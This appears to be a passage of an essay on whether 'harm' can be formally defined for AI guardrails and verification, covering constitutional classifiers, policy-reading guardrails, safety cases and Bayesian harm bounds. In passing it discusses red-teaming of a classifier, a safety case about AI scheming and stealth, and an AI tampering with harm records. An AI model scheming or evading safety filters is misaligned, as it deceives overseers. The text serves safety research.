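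The counterexamples are also hard to use. Each one is a point in the space of activations, and Kezins and colleagues say that nobody can turn it back into text. A developer therefore cannot look at it and tell whether it corresponds to a hateful message, a harmless one or no message at all, as they could with a misclassified picture of a stop sign.

The guarantee applies only to the last layer of the classifier and to the kinds of harm in the labelled set. Kezins and colleagues point out that their 10,000 prompts contain nothing about weapons, privacy or self-harm, so a classifier could let through every request for help with making a nerve agent without changing its certified share.

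## The view that the definition should stay in ordinary language

Kezins and colleagues used 10,000 hateful prompts as a definition of harm, and none of them concern nerve agents. The sentence "Do not help anyone make a chemical weapon" would fill that gap. It also covers requests that nobody has thought of yet, and any reader can object to it or propose a better one. Many developers of guardrail classifiers therefore define harm in words and rely on a capable reader, usually a language model, to interpret the words in each case.

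The best argument for keeping the definition in ordinary language is that a formal definition fixes in advance how a word applies to cases its writers never considered. If a pedestrian is defined as a "person going on foot", a verifier would apply the phrase literally and exclude someone in a wheelchair, but a human driver knows what the rule is for and stops anyway. Judges also consider a rule's purpose when they apply words such as "reasonable", and they can explain their reading to the people it affects.

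A verifier cannot use a definition written in ordinary language, so something has to turn the words into a yes-or-no answer. Companies mostly use a trained model for this. Some researchers would rather keep several formal readings of the definition, give each one a probability, and have the system act cautiously while it is unsure which is right.

### From a written list to a classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the AI company Anthropic built a filter for dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information from a written list of forbidden and permitted content, which they call a constitution. In their example about chemical weapons, the constitution forbids information on acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals but permits explanations of high-school chemistry or the properties of household chemicals. They found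 that listing the permitted content is essential, because otherwise the filter refuses too many harmless requests.

A language model trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse then writes requests for every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translate and reword these examples for variety, add ordinary harmless requests from other sources, and train two classifiers on the result. One checks what the user writes. The other scores the chatbot's answer as it is being written and stops it if the score passes a threshold.

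Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version, offering up to $15,000 for a method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had obtained all ten answers at even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. That version also refused many harmless requests. A later version refused over 95% of the attacks in an automated test, compared with 14% without the classifiers. This version increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computing needed by 23.7%.

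These results are good evidence that a short written list can produce an effective filter for a narrow subject. But a classifier does the filtering, so if a request falls between "explaining high-school chemistry" and "purifying restricted chemicals", the outcome depends on the examples that the language model happened to write and on what the classifier learned from them. Only testing can show whether the classifier does what the constitution's writers intended. The constitution's practical advantage over a labelled set is that its writers can change a sentence and generate new examples.

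*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a more elaborate constitution, which its developers fix before generating any training data. For each kind of harm, the constitution also lists legitimate contexts such as journalism, legal discussion and support for victims. The developers use the constitution to write harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in topic and vocabulary but differ in intent. This helps when the intent is visible in the prompt, but a nurse and a poisoner who ask for the lethal dose of a medicine in identical words still get the same result.

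### Models that read the policy

The classifiers of Sharma and colleagues store their policy only in their trained weights, so a new policy requires new training. Other guardrails take the policy as input each time they judge a message. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained models to apply rules that the user writes. They report that these models detect traditional kinds of harm better than guardrails with fixed categories do, and detect violations of freely written rules about as well as the leading reasoning models of the time.

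*LPG* (2026) gives a formal description of the task. The guardrail f receives some content x and a policy of K written rules, p₁ to p_K. It returns a verdict y and the set P* of rules that the content violates:

$$f(x,\{p_1,\dots,p_K\})=(y,P^*),\qquad y\in\{\text{safe},\text{unsafe}\}.$$

The rules are ordinary sentences, and nothing in the formula determines when content violates one, so it is less formal than it looks. It does record the reasons for a verdict. If the guardrail returns "unsafe, rule 4", a person can read rule 4 and disagree.

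Companies can also define harm differently. *SafePyramid* (2026) gives the examples of a short-video platform that wants a policy for young users and a gaming forum that needs rules for posts about cheating. *SingGuard* (2026) was trained on examples in which the same content gets different labels under different rules. For anyone who thinks harm depends on the setting, this flexibility is an advantage over a single formula.

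Policies written in ordinary language can become very long. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a definition of harassment of more than 300 lines, all of which a language model reads for every conversation. According to the paper, each rule is there because some borderline case would be unresolved without it. Redwood Research's guidance on injuries grew to eight pages. People who write a policy in ordinary language still have to decide hard cases, but they can decide them one at a time and use the policy before they have finished.

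The main technical worry is that the model may ignore the written policy. *LPG* reports that when models reason freely, they tend to skim the policy and rely on what they learned about safety in training. It therefore makes the model analyse the user's intent, then select the relevant rules and assess each one before giving a verdict. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests for the problem by changing the rules that apply to an image. Many existing guardrails recognised risky images but did not reliably change their verdicts when the rules changed, so the written policy was not really the definition they used.

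A definition can also include a score threshold that the policy doesn't state. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) applies the rules of the social network Bluesky with a small model called Shieldstral. The model scores each post on ten questions, one for each kind of harm, and receives the full policy with every question. If every score is below 0.5, the post stays up without moderation. Otherwise it gets the label with the highest score. The 0.5 threshold is the model's default setting, and it determines what happens to borderline posts.

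A model can also learn to obey a policy without learning to apply it as a judge. In *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) write compliance as a function V(S, x, y), which is 1 if answer y to prompt x is safe under the written rules S and 0 otherwise. They trained models to give safe answers and then asked them to judge answers by the same rules. The models' own answers became safer, but one model became worse at judging, and another stayed close to random guessing. The correct verdicts came from a guardrail model, Llama Guard 3, so the test measured agreement with that model rather than with people.

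Zhang and colleagues then trained models only to judge their own answers, using about 6,000 examples with explanations from a stronger model. These models also gave safer answers, including to kinds of attack that the training had not covered. This gives some support to the view that models can learn what a rule means. But the rules ask whether an answer could "cause real-world harm if acted upon" and then list examples, from violent crime and unsafe medical advice to election misinformation. The list helps the model recognise harm, but the definition is still circular because it uses the word "harm".

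### Severe harm in safety cases

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out the company's plans for preventing severe harm from very capable AI systems. It defines an incident as severe if it is "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and deliberately leaves the exact threshold open. The definition includes the permanent destruction of humanity but excludes harms that happen regularly, such as a fatal self-driving car crash. For everything in between, the company argues that society should decide, based on its own tolerance for risk and idea of harm.

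This is a reasonable position on who should decide, and better than a company quietly choosing a threshold that suits it. In practice, DeepMind sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack, and maps them to scores on test tasks.

The open threshold caused trouble when outsiders tried to check one of DeepMind's arguments. In a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company argued that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It reasoned that the model would need both a basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a top human expert to cause such harm, and that it lacks at least one of them.

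*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the safety case never defines "severe harm". It argues that reviewers can't assess a claim about a property unless the property is fully defined, and that the company has to state what scale of harm it means because society has reached no consensus on what counts as severe. The six reviewers adopted their own threshold: a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

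The reviewers dispute that severe harm requires exceptional stealth, and offer two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. In August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The CrowdStrike losses pass the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, but the reported Knight Capital loss does not, so by their own definition the second accident isn't an example of severe harm.

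The two definitions also use different kinds of criteria. A plane crash that kills 150 people is severe by the reviewers' threshold. DeepMind excludes harms that happen regularly, and since a crash of that size happens somewhere every few years, it is unclear whether the company would count it. People can agree that a pandemic is severe without settling this. But a safety case claims that something will not happen, and people can check that claim only if they agree on what it rules out.

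### Guaranteed safe AI

Researchers who want guarantees have tried to use vague words without treating them as exact. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model predicts how a system's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier calculates how well the system meets the specification in the modelled world. Seshia and Halpern are co-authors, and the three parts resemble, respectively, the inputs E and Φ and the verifier in Seshia's account of verification.

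In the formal version, a policy π gives the system's choice of action in every situation, m is the world model, and the specification ψ assigns a number to each pair:

$$\psi(\pi,m)\in[0,1].$$

The number could be the probability that the system never injures anyone. The verifier calculates or estimates it, and the system passes if the result is in a range that people have agreed to accept, so the guarantee need not be absolute. Dalrymple and colleagues want the acceptable level of risk to be set by collective deliberation, not by the developer.

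They acknowledge that specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would require a very detailed world model. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody can reliably read a belief out of a neural network. They also call "harm" a vague predicate, meaning that people disagree about whether it applies in some cases even when they know all the facts.

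Instead of insisting on one kind of specification, they rank eight, according to how much safety each would provide if somebody implemented it successfully:

| Level | Specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | |
| 1 | People judge the system by intuition | Testers rate a chatbot's answers |
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI system | A guardrail reads a harassment policy |
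| 3 | Hand-written formulas for limited properties | A car keeps a safe distance |
| 4 | A logical formula with trained networks for some concepts | A specification network recognises stop signs |
| 5 | A formula with parts that AI writes and people audit | |
| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties | A causal definition of harm for all situations |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want | |

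A written policy ranks near the bottom, because its effect depends on a model that nobody fully understands. The paper also warns that a stand-in for harm may match people's judgement in normal situations but fail once a capable system optimises against it. However, the ranking assumes that each level has been achieved, and nobody has achieved levels 6 or 7 for harmful advice. The paper sketches a definition of harm similar to that of Beckers and colleagues, and says that applying it in a complex world model would be "to put it mildly, a challenge". Critics doubt that the programme as a whole is feasible.

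Since any single specification may be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several, or a probability distribution over them. For example, suppose a hospital permits a harm of at most 10 per 100 patients. Drug A causes a harm of 0 per 100 under Richens and colleagues' definition and 20 per 100 under Beckers and colleagues' definition. If a drug has to pass under both definitions, the hospital rejects drug A. If the hospital instead gives Richens and colleagues' definition a probability of 70% and the other 30%, the expected harm is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 20 = 6 per 100, and it accepts drug A. Drug B causes a harm of 20 per 100 under both definitions, so the hospital rejects it either way.

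Requiring a drug to pass both definitions is more cautious, but with enough definitions the hospital would reject every drug. Assigning each definition a probability avoids this, but somebody has to choose the probabilities, and it isn't obvious what evidence could show that one definition of harm is 70% likely to be right.

### The most cautious plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work out how a verifier in this framework could handle such uncertainty. They treat harm as a yes-or-no variable H, equal to 1 if an action leads to harm and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of harm depends on a theory τ, a hypothesis about how the world works. They assume that somebody has specified harm, possibly in ordinary language, and that different theories can contain different interpretations of it.

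Nobody knows which theory is true, but data D make some theories more plausible than others. By Bayes' rule, the weight of each theory is proportional to its initial weight, or prior, multiplied by the probability it gave to the data:

$$P(\tau\mid D)\;\propto\;P(\tau)\,P(D\mid\tau).$$

Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority could outvote that member, so an average of the members' estimates may be too low. The most pessimistic member's estimate can never be too low, but that member's theory may be absurd. They therefore look for a theory that is pessimistic and plausible.

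Suppose a medical AI system is considering a dose for a patient, and three theories differ on how sensitive such patients are to the drug. The theories also predict different blood test results for similar patients, so testing those patients provides evidence about which theory is true.

| | Low sensitivity | Medium sensitivity | High sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
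| Chance that a test is positive | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chance that the dose causes harm | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Weight after 4 tests, 2 positive | 0.349 | 0.511 | 0.140 |
| That weight × chance of harm | 0.003 | 0.051 | **0.084** |
| Weight after 20 tests, 10 positive | 0.019 | 0.974 | 0.007 |
| That weight × chance of harm | 0.0002 | **0.097** | 0.004 |

After four tests, the average estimate of harm is 0.003 + 0.051 + 0.084, or about 14%. The rule of Bengio and colleagues instead uses the estimate from the theory with the largest product of weight and harm. That theory is high sensitivity, and its estimate is 60%. If the limit is 20%, the average permits the dose and the rule blocks it. Blocking the dose is needlessly strict if medium sensitivity is true, because the real risk is then 10%, but if high sensitivity is true, the average would have permitted a 60% risk. After 20 tests, the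 rule picks medium sensitivity and its estimate falls to 10%.

In symbols, if τ* is the true theory and τ̃ is the one that the rule picks, then with enough data

$$P(H=1\mid x,\tau^*,D)\;\le\;P(H=1\mid x,\tilde\tau,D),$$

where x stands for the action and its circumstances. The proof is short. The rule picks τ̃ because its product of weight and harm is at least as large as that of any other theory, including τ*. Once the data have given τ* the largest weight, τ̃ can only have a product that large if its estimate of harm is at least as high as that of τ*.

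If high sensitivity is true, the probability of four negative tests in a row is only 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. But if that happens, low sensitivity has a weight of 0.91 and the largest product, so the rule uses an estimate of 1% when the real risk is 60%. The theorem guarantees that this kind of error stops with enough data, but it doesn't give the number of observations needed.

The theorem also assumes that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, that the theories can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on (there may be infinitely many), and that no two of them make identical predictions about the data. It further assumes that the observations are independent and come from the same source. Independence is unrealistic for an AI system that acts, because its actions affect what it observes next.

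Bengio and colleagues therefore prove a second bound that doesn't need independence. They rank the theories by weight and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest estimate of harm among the theories they keep. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, the bound holds at every moment with probability at least 1 − δ.

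In the example, the smallest prior is 0.2. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and α has to be below 0.01. With α = 0.009, the rule drops the high-sensitivity theory after the 20 tests, since its weight is only 0.007, and the estimate is 10%. For 99% confidence, α has to be below 0.002, so the high-sensitivity theory stays and the estimate is 60%. A user who wants more certainty will have more harmless actions blocked. The user also has to guess how small the prior of the true theory might be, which is harder with a million theories than with three.

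### A test with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested both rules in a simple simulated game. In each of up to 25 rounds, a player chooses one of ten levers, and each lever gives a random reward around its own average. The averages depend on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, so there are 1,024 possible theories about the list. If a reward exceeds a certain limit, the machine explodes and the game ends. The player wants high rewards, which conflicts with safety.

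The researchers compared the two rules with a guardrail that uses the average estimate of harm and with one that uses the true theory. Each blocks a lever if its estimate exceeds a threshold. Over 10,000 games, the second rule blocked almost everything when α was close to zero, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to one, it blocked little and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as the average estimate. The first rule, whose assumptions the game violates, was as cautious as the second with a small α.

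Even perfect knowledge did not make the game safe at a loose threshold. If the guardrail permits a 10% risk in every round, the chance of an explosion within 25 rounds can reach 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%. A limit on the risk of harm from each action can therefore still allow a high risk over a long series of actions.

The experiment shows how the bounds behave, but it doesn't test whether they can handle the meaning of a word, because harm in the game is formally defined as a payment above a limit and every theory uses that definition.

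### Turning words into a variable

Bengio and colleagues list the representation of harm among their open problems. Their method needs some process that produces information about harm, though it doesn't require developers to write down a safety rule, and they leave building that process to future work. They consider labeling enough examples by hand impractical, and point instead to an earlier proposal by Bengio in which a system learns to interpret sentences as formal variables with probabilities. Since a sentence can have several interpretations, the system would keep a probability distribution over them.

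Data can narrow down these interpretations only if they predict different observations. Bengio and colleagues discuss two theories that may not. In one, H is 1 when harm has occurred, and in the other, H is 1 when someone has recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, so their relative weight does not change. The first bound requires theories that make different predictions, so it does not apply. The second bound does apply, and a small enough α keeps both theories on the list. The system can then avoid tampering with the records if the first theory counts tampering as harm.

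Two interpretations of an ordinary word can be just as hard to tell apart using evidence. Suppose one interpretation of harm includes distress, the other includes only physical injury, and both lead to the same predictions about what people will do and feel. No observation of events will favour either, so the cautious rule would count distress as harm however much evidence is collected. Records of how people use the word could distinguish the two interpretations, but only if people use it consistently.

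## The view that no complete definition can be written

The cautious rule of Bengio and colleagues works only if the true theory is somewhere on its list. If the theories also interpret the word "harm" differently, one of those interpretations has to be right. Some philosophers, computer scientists and engineers doubt that any exact interpretation is right. They think every definition a verifier could use will get some cases wrong, however long people work on it. Philosophers made this argument about ordinary words long before anyone wanted to verify AI systems.

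### Games, weapons and water

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asks what all games have in common, and urges the reader to look at actual games instead of assuming they must share something. Many games have winners and losers, but patience has only one player, and a child throwing a ball against a wall and catching it isn't competing with anyone. Chess takes skill, while some dice games are pure luck. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is fun, but nobody wins. Wittgenstein finds overlapping similarities, like the resemblances in a family, but no feature that all games share.

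He also imagines someone who asks a friend to show the children a game. The friend teaches them to gamble with dice, and the first person objects that he didn't mean that sort of game. The objection is fair even if gambling never crossed his mind when he asked. Similarly, a developer who tells a chatbot not to cause harm can recognise a case she meant to exclude without ever having had a rule that excluded it.

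Wittgenstein thinks that the ordinary use of "game" has no exact boundary, but that anyone can draw one for a particular purpose, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did for "dangerous" with their following distance.

The philosopher Bernard Suits later defined playing a game, in short, as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles (*The Grasshopper*, 1978). This fits golf, since carrying the ball to the hole would be much easier than hitting it there. It doesn't fit ring-a-ring-a-roses, which has no obstacle, so one must either accept that it isn't a game or reject the definition. The same choice arises for causal definitions of harm in the case of the officer and the drowning soldier.

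Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis tested the idea of family resemblance in *Family Resemblances* (1975). They used six categories, including furniture, clothing and weapons, with 20 items in each. The weapons ranged from guns and knives to screwdrivers and words. Students listed the attributes of the items, and other people rated how good an example of its category each item was. Rosch and Mervis weighted each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it, then added up the weights for each item, so a high total meant that an item had a lot in common with many other members.

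The totals correlated closely with the ratings (0.84 to 0.94). The five most typical pieces of clothing had 21 attributes in common and the five least typical had none, so no attribute on the students' lists can have belonged to all 20. If "harm" has this structure, people will recognise a stabbing as harm at once and hesitate over hurt feelings, and they won't be able to name a feature that decides whether each is harm.

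Ratings like these don't prove that a definition is missing, however. In *What Some Concepts Might Not Be* (1983), Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman found that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, although "odd number" has an exact definition. People who list attributes quickly may also overlook one that all the items share.

*Against Definitions* (Fodor, Garrett, Walker and Parkes, 1980) argues more from the failure of past attempts. Apart from technical terms and a few favourites such as "bachelor", hardly any proposed definition of an ordinary word has survived scrutiny. Jerry Fodor's best example, from an essay published the following year, is the verb "paint". If a paint factory explodes and covers the neighbours in paint, it hasn't painted them, so painting something can't just mean covering its surface with paint. Requiring a person to do the covering isn't enough,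 because Michelangelo covered the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel with paint, but he painted a picture on the ceiling, which is different from painting the ceiling. Adding that the person must want the surface covered doesn't work either, because Michelangelo wants his brush covered when he dips it in paint, and he isn't painting his brush.

Definitions of harm have a similar history of repairs and new counterexamples, from Batman's heart attack to the drowning soldier. This history is evidence, but not proof, that the next attempt will fail too.

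Fodor and colleagues also ran an experiment. If people understood "John killed Mary" by unpacking it into "John caused Mary to die", the sentence would have a hidden structure, which should affect how closely related people feel its words are. Participants' judgements reflected hidden structure in other kinds of sentence, but not in this one. This is evidence about how people process words, but a verifier only needs a formula that gives the same answers as people do, whether or not it matches any definition in their heads. The paint example therefore matters more for verification than the experiment does.

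Hilary Putnam's *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) argues that the world partly determines what a word applies to. He imagines a distant planet with a liquid that looks, tastes and behaves like water but is chemically different. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a person on Earth and his double there could have had the same thoughts about "water" while referring to different liquids. A definition based on what people in 1750 believed, such as "the clear liquid that fills lakes and quenches thirst", would have covered both liquids.

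Breathing in asbestos was harmful before anyone knew it. People who called it harmless used the word in its usual sense but were wrong about asbestos. If developers base a definition of harm on current opinion, the definition will include that opinion's mistakes.

Putnam's example gives less support to the impossibility view than people sometimes suppose. Chemists did find out what all water has in common, and a verifier could use their answer. Harmful things may have no such common property to discover. Medical research can show that asbestos causes cancer, but it can't show whether hurt feelings count as harm.

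### Measuring harm in bits

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, tries to turn this kind of scepticism into a theorem. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Let O be the true answer to whether a situation is harmful. If a share p of situations are harmful, the entropy of O is

$$H(O)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This is 1 bit if half of all situations are harmful, and 0 if all of them are or none are. Let I be what the system's specification implies about the situation. The mutual information I(O;I) is the number of bits by which knowing I reduces the uncertainty about O. The theorem states that if harm is external to the specification, then

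$$I(O;I)<H(O).$$

In other words, a specification always carries less information about harm than harm contains. Young illustrates this with a hypothetical medical triage system in which harm has an entropy of 0.8 bits, as it would if about 24% of situations were harmful. The specification captures 0.4 bits, which resolves half of the uncertainty, and according to the theorem no improvement could resolve all of it.

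The inequality fails in a simple case. Suppose there are only two situations, which are equally common. In the first, a patient receives a harmless pill, and in the second, a poisonous one. The entropy of harm is 1 bit. The rule "the second situation is harmful" is always right, so it carries the full bit of information about harm. The rule matches the facts even though whether a pill is poisonous depends on chemistry and the human body, which are external to the rule.

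Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, derives the inequality from this externality and the data processing inequality, which states that processing a signal cannot add information to it. But the data processing inequality only shows that the specification carries at most as much information as harm contains, so the two could be equal. Young applies the theorem to any concept with positive entropy, H(O) > 0, and treats this as a sign of ambiguity, but positive entropy only means that some situations are harmful and others aren't. *What is Harm?* defines harm as a function on states of the world. If each state has exactly one correct verdict, a rule that copies the function loses no information.

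A weaker version of the theorem does hold. Suppose that people give different verdicts on the same situation, and let O be the verdict of a randomly chosen person. A rule r can use only the situation S, so the data processing inequality gives

$$I(O;r(S))\;\le\;H(O)-H(O\mid S).$$

The last term is the uncertainty that remains about a person's verdict when one knows everything about the situation. If it is above zero, no rule based only on the situation can predict every verdict.

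For example, suppose the pill isn't poisonous but causes a week of anxiety, and 80% of people call this harmful and 20% don't.

| | Poisonous pill | Pill that causes anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all verdicts that are "harmful" | 50% | 40% |
| Entropy of the verdicts, H(O) | 1 bit | 0.97 bits |
| Uncertainty left once the situation is known | 0 | 0.36 bits |
| Most that any rule can capture | 1 bit | 0.61 bits |

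Even the best rule for the second pill gets a tenth of all verdicts wrong, because it has to give a single answer about the anxiety. More data or a longer specification would not reduce this error.

Developers can avoid this limit by changing what they want to predict. If "harmful" means what most people would call harmful, there is again one correct verdict on the anxiety, and a rule can match it. But the 20% who disagree are then wrong by definition. Developers could also make the rule depend on who is judging, which is roughly what companies do when they write their own guardrail policies.

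The same inequality also limits rules based on only part of the situation, such as a filter that receives identical messages from the nurse and the poisoner, even if everyone agrees about both cases.

The size of the loss depends on how often people disagree, which researchers can measure. Young suggests estimating the entropy of harm through large studies of how people differ over written ethical cases. Such studies would mainly measure the uncertainty that remains within each case, which is what matters for the limit. *What is Harm?* labels three of its claims as conjectures, so its argument for impossibility depends on the theorem, and the part of the theorem that still holds is about disagreement.

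*The Alignment Trap* (2025) makes a related argument about length, claiming that a truly safe policy would take more information to specify than any feasible neural network could store. Its proof sketch assumes that real-world safety consists of a large number of independent and arbitrary rules, such as laws and taboos, which nobody can summarise. The conclusion follows if there are enough of these rules, but the sketch doesn't estimate their number. A million rules of 100 characters each would take up 100 megabytes, while the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, the largest of the three models that Kezins and colleagues tested, take up about 16 gigabytes. The rules may also be less independent than the proof assumes, since laws against stabbing, poisoning and strangling share an obvious purpose.

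Its other theorem is about how rare safe functions are. There are 2^(2^m) functions that take m yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output, so with three inputs there are 256. If only one of them is safe, a randomly chosen function has a 1 in 256 chance of being safe, and the chance shrinks extremely fast as m grows. But something rare can still be easy to define. The paper's own example of a single safe function is the one that always outputs zero, which can be specified in a few words.

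### What engineers expect to be able to specify

Engineers who doubt that proofs can establish safety in the real world argue from what it would take to specify particular kinds of harm, and rarely appeal to theorems about meaning. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) responds to the guaranteed safe AI programme and to an earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, which proposed that machines for making DNA should come with proofs that they cannot make anything dangerous.

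Dickson argues that a complete definition of harm would require specifying which genetic sequences are harmful, which biologists are nowhere near able to do. A sequence can harm people in several ways, for instance as part of a virus or by altering a person's own cells. Even for viruses alone, he thinks a precise prediction of harm would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. It would also be hard to measure the body accurately enough to start such a simulation. When scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes, so mapping a whole brain would take about a million times as much.

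He expects misinformation to be even harder to define. A genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context, so a definition can't rely only on whether the content is true. The modeller also can't know in advance whose beliefs to model, because the user might post a chatbot's answer online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger.

Dickson thinks engineers were right to use formal verification to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. But they proved only that the software was free of certain bugs, not that the rover would land. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

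Hatfield-Dodds (2024) makes a similar argument in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, but with more sympathy for the tools, since he maintains Hypothesis, a widely used program that automatically searches for inputs that break other programs. He objects that a proof relative to a world model and a safety specification does not solve the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. Proving that a DNA sequence is safe for humans, he says, would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

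Omohundro answered both in online comments. He and Tegmark had never meant that a machine should work out which sequences are harmful. A biosafety board would approve a list L of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else:

$$\forall x:\quad \mathrm{Makes}(x)\ \Rightarrow\ x\in L .$$

This formula doesn't contain the word "harmful", and a verifier could work with it. A commenter under Dickson's post had made the same complaint, that the post attacked a more ambitious proposal than the original. A clear drawback is that the machine also refuses every harmless sequence the board hasn't yet considered. The approach also relies on the board's judgement, as other laboratory safety rules already do.

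Nora Ammann, one of the people behind the guaranteed safe AI paper, offers a more general reply in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a specification doesn't have to be exact if it errs in the safe direction. The technical name for this is a sound overapproximation. Instead of defining harm, engineers find a broader condition R that they can define and that includes all the harmful cases:

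$$\forall x:\quad \mathrm{Harmful}(x)\ \Rightarrow\ R(x).$$

If the system never does anything that meets condition R, it never does anything harmful. Ammann's example is a virus that cannot enter human cells and therefore cannot infect anyone. Scientists could rule out infection by checking whether any of the virus's proteins could get it into a cell, without having to predict what would happen to the body over the following years. She acknowledges that the test would also rule out some useful gene therapies.

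This is a good answer to the demand for whole-body simulations, because it replaces a definition of harm with a necessary condition for harm, which is often much easier to find. The condition still has to cover every harmful case, and no one can prove that it does while "harmful" has no definition. For infection, there is a strong biological reason to believe that it does. The test would miss the other routes Dickson mentions, because a sequence can alter a cell even if it cannot enter one unaided.

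Nobody knows a useful R for a chatbot. Harmful and harmless answers both consist of words, and a condition broad enough to include all harmful text would probably include most of what people want from a chatbot. Ammann agrees that natural language is so open-ended that formally specifying safety there seems intractable. She recommends the approach for areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and for removing exploitable bugs from critical software, but not for chatbots.

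She also argues that other approaches to AI safety face the same gap between what people intend and what they write down, and that an explicit specification at least lets outsiders find the mistakes. For example, anyone can see and dispute the default level of welfare in the causal definitions of harm.

In a comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds objected that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but about powerful general AI systems when arguing that it is important. He called the claim that useful overapproximations are feasible "risible" and said he would like to see a demonstration. He supported monitoring a system while it runs, but pointed out that a real guarantee would make this unnecessary. Another commenter asked how anyone would build a sound overapproximation of human psychology. A third largely agreed with Hatfield-Dodds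 but thought the plans for software security worth saving, and someone else replied that it was unfair to expect demonstrations less than a year after the paper appeared.

By the end of the exchange, the two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests, since neither expects a formal definition of harmful text. They still disagree about how many physical systems have a condition R that is both provable and loose enough to leave the system useful, and a working example would do more to settle that than further argument. Dickson also raises a problem that better AI mathematicians won't solve on their own. They can find proofs faster, but the difficulty lies in the model and the specification that a proof starts from.

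### Why undecidability is a different limit

People who argue that harm cannot be formalised sometimes cite Rice's theorem, a result in computer science. Alan Turing had proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to every property of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written, unless all programs have the property or none do. Causing harm is presumably a property that some programs have and others lack, so no procedure can determine for every program whether it causes harm.

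Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a version for AI systems. They call a program harmful if it enters certain "pre-defined" harmful states. Suppose an AI system A inspects programs and answers "harmful", "harmless" or "don't know". It is accurate if it never gives a wrong verdict, though it may decline to give one. Suppose also that A always finishes and doesn't itself enter a harmful state. Now somebody writes a program D that does the following:

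1. D runs A on D's own code.
2. If A answers "harmless", D enters a harmful state.
3. If A answers anything else, D stops.

If A calls D harmless, A is wrong, because D then does something harmful. If A calls D harmful, A is also wrong, because D stops. An accurate A must therefore answer "don't know", in which case D is harmless. People who trust A to be accurate can quickly work out that D is harmless, so they can solve a problem that A can't. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that, under their strict definitions of the terms, no AI system can be accurate, trusted and as good as humans at this kind of task all at once.

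The argument works equally well if the harmful state is something exact, such as deleting a particular file, so it has no bearing on whether anybody can define harm. The program D would still defeat A if there were a complete formal definition that philosophers agreed on. The theorem assumes that harmful states are already defined, so it would have nothing to apply to if philosophers proved that no definition exists. Panigrahy and Sharan list the difficulty of formally specifying safety objectives as a problem in addition to the ones they prove.

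Without a definition, nobody can state what a proof should show, even for a single simple system, whereas undecidability only rules out a method that works for every possible program. Engineers can still prove that a particular lift never moves with its doors open, and Omohundro points out that they can design systems to be easy to verify. Panigrahy and Sharan describe their results as worst-case and accept that a system could solve a vast number of interesting problems. Rice's theorem in its usual form doesn't apply to a neural network with a fixed number of inputs and steps, since in principle somebody could check every input one by one.

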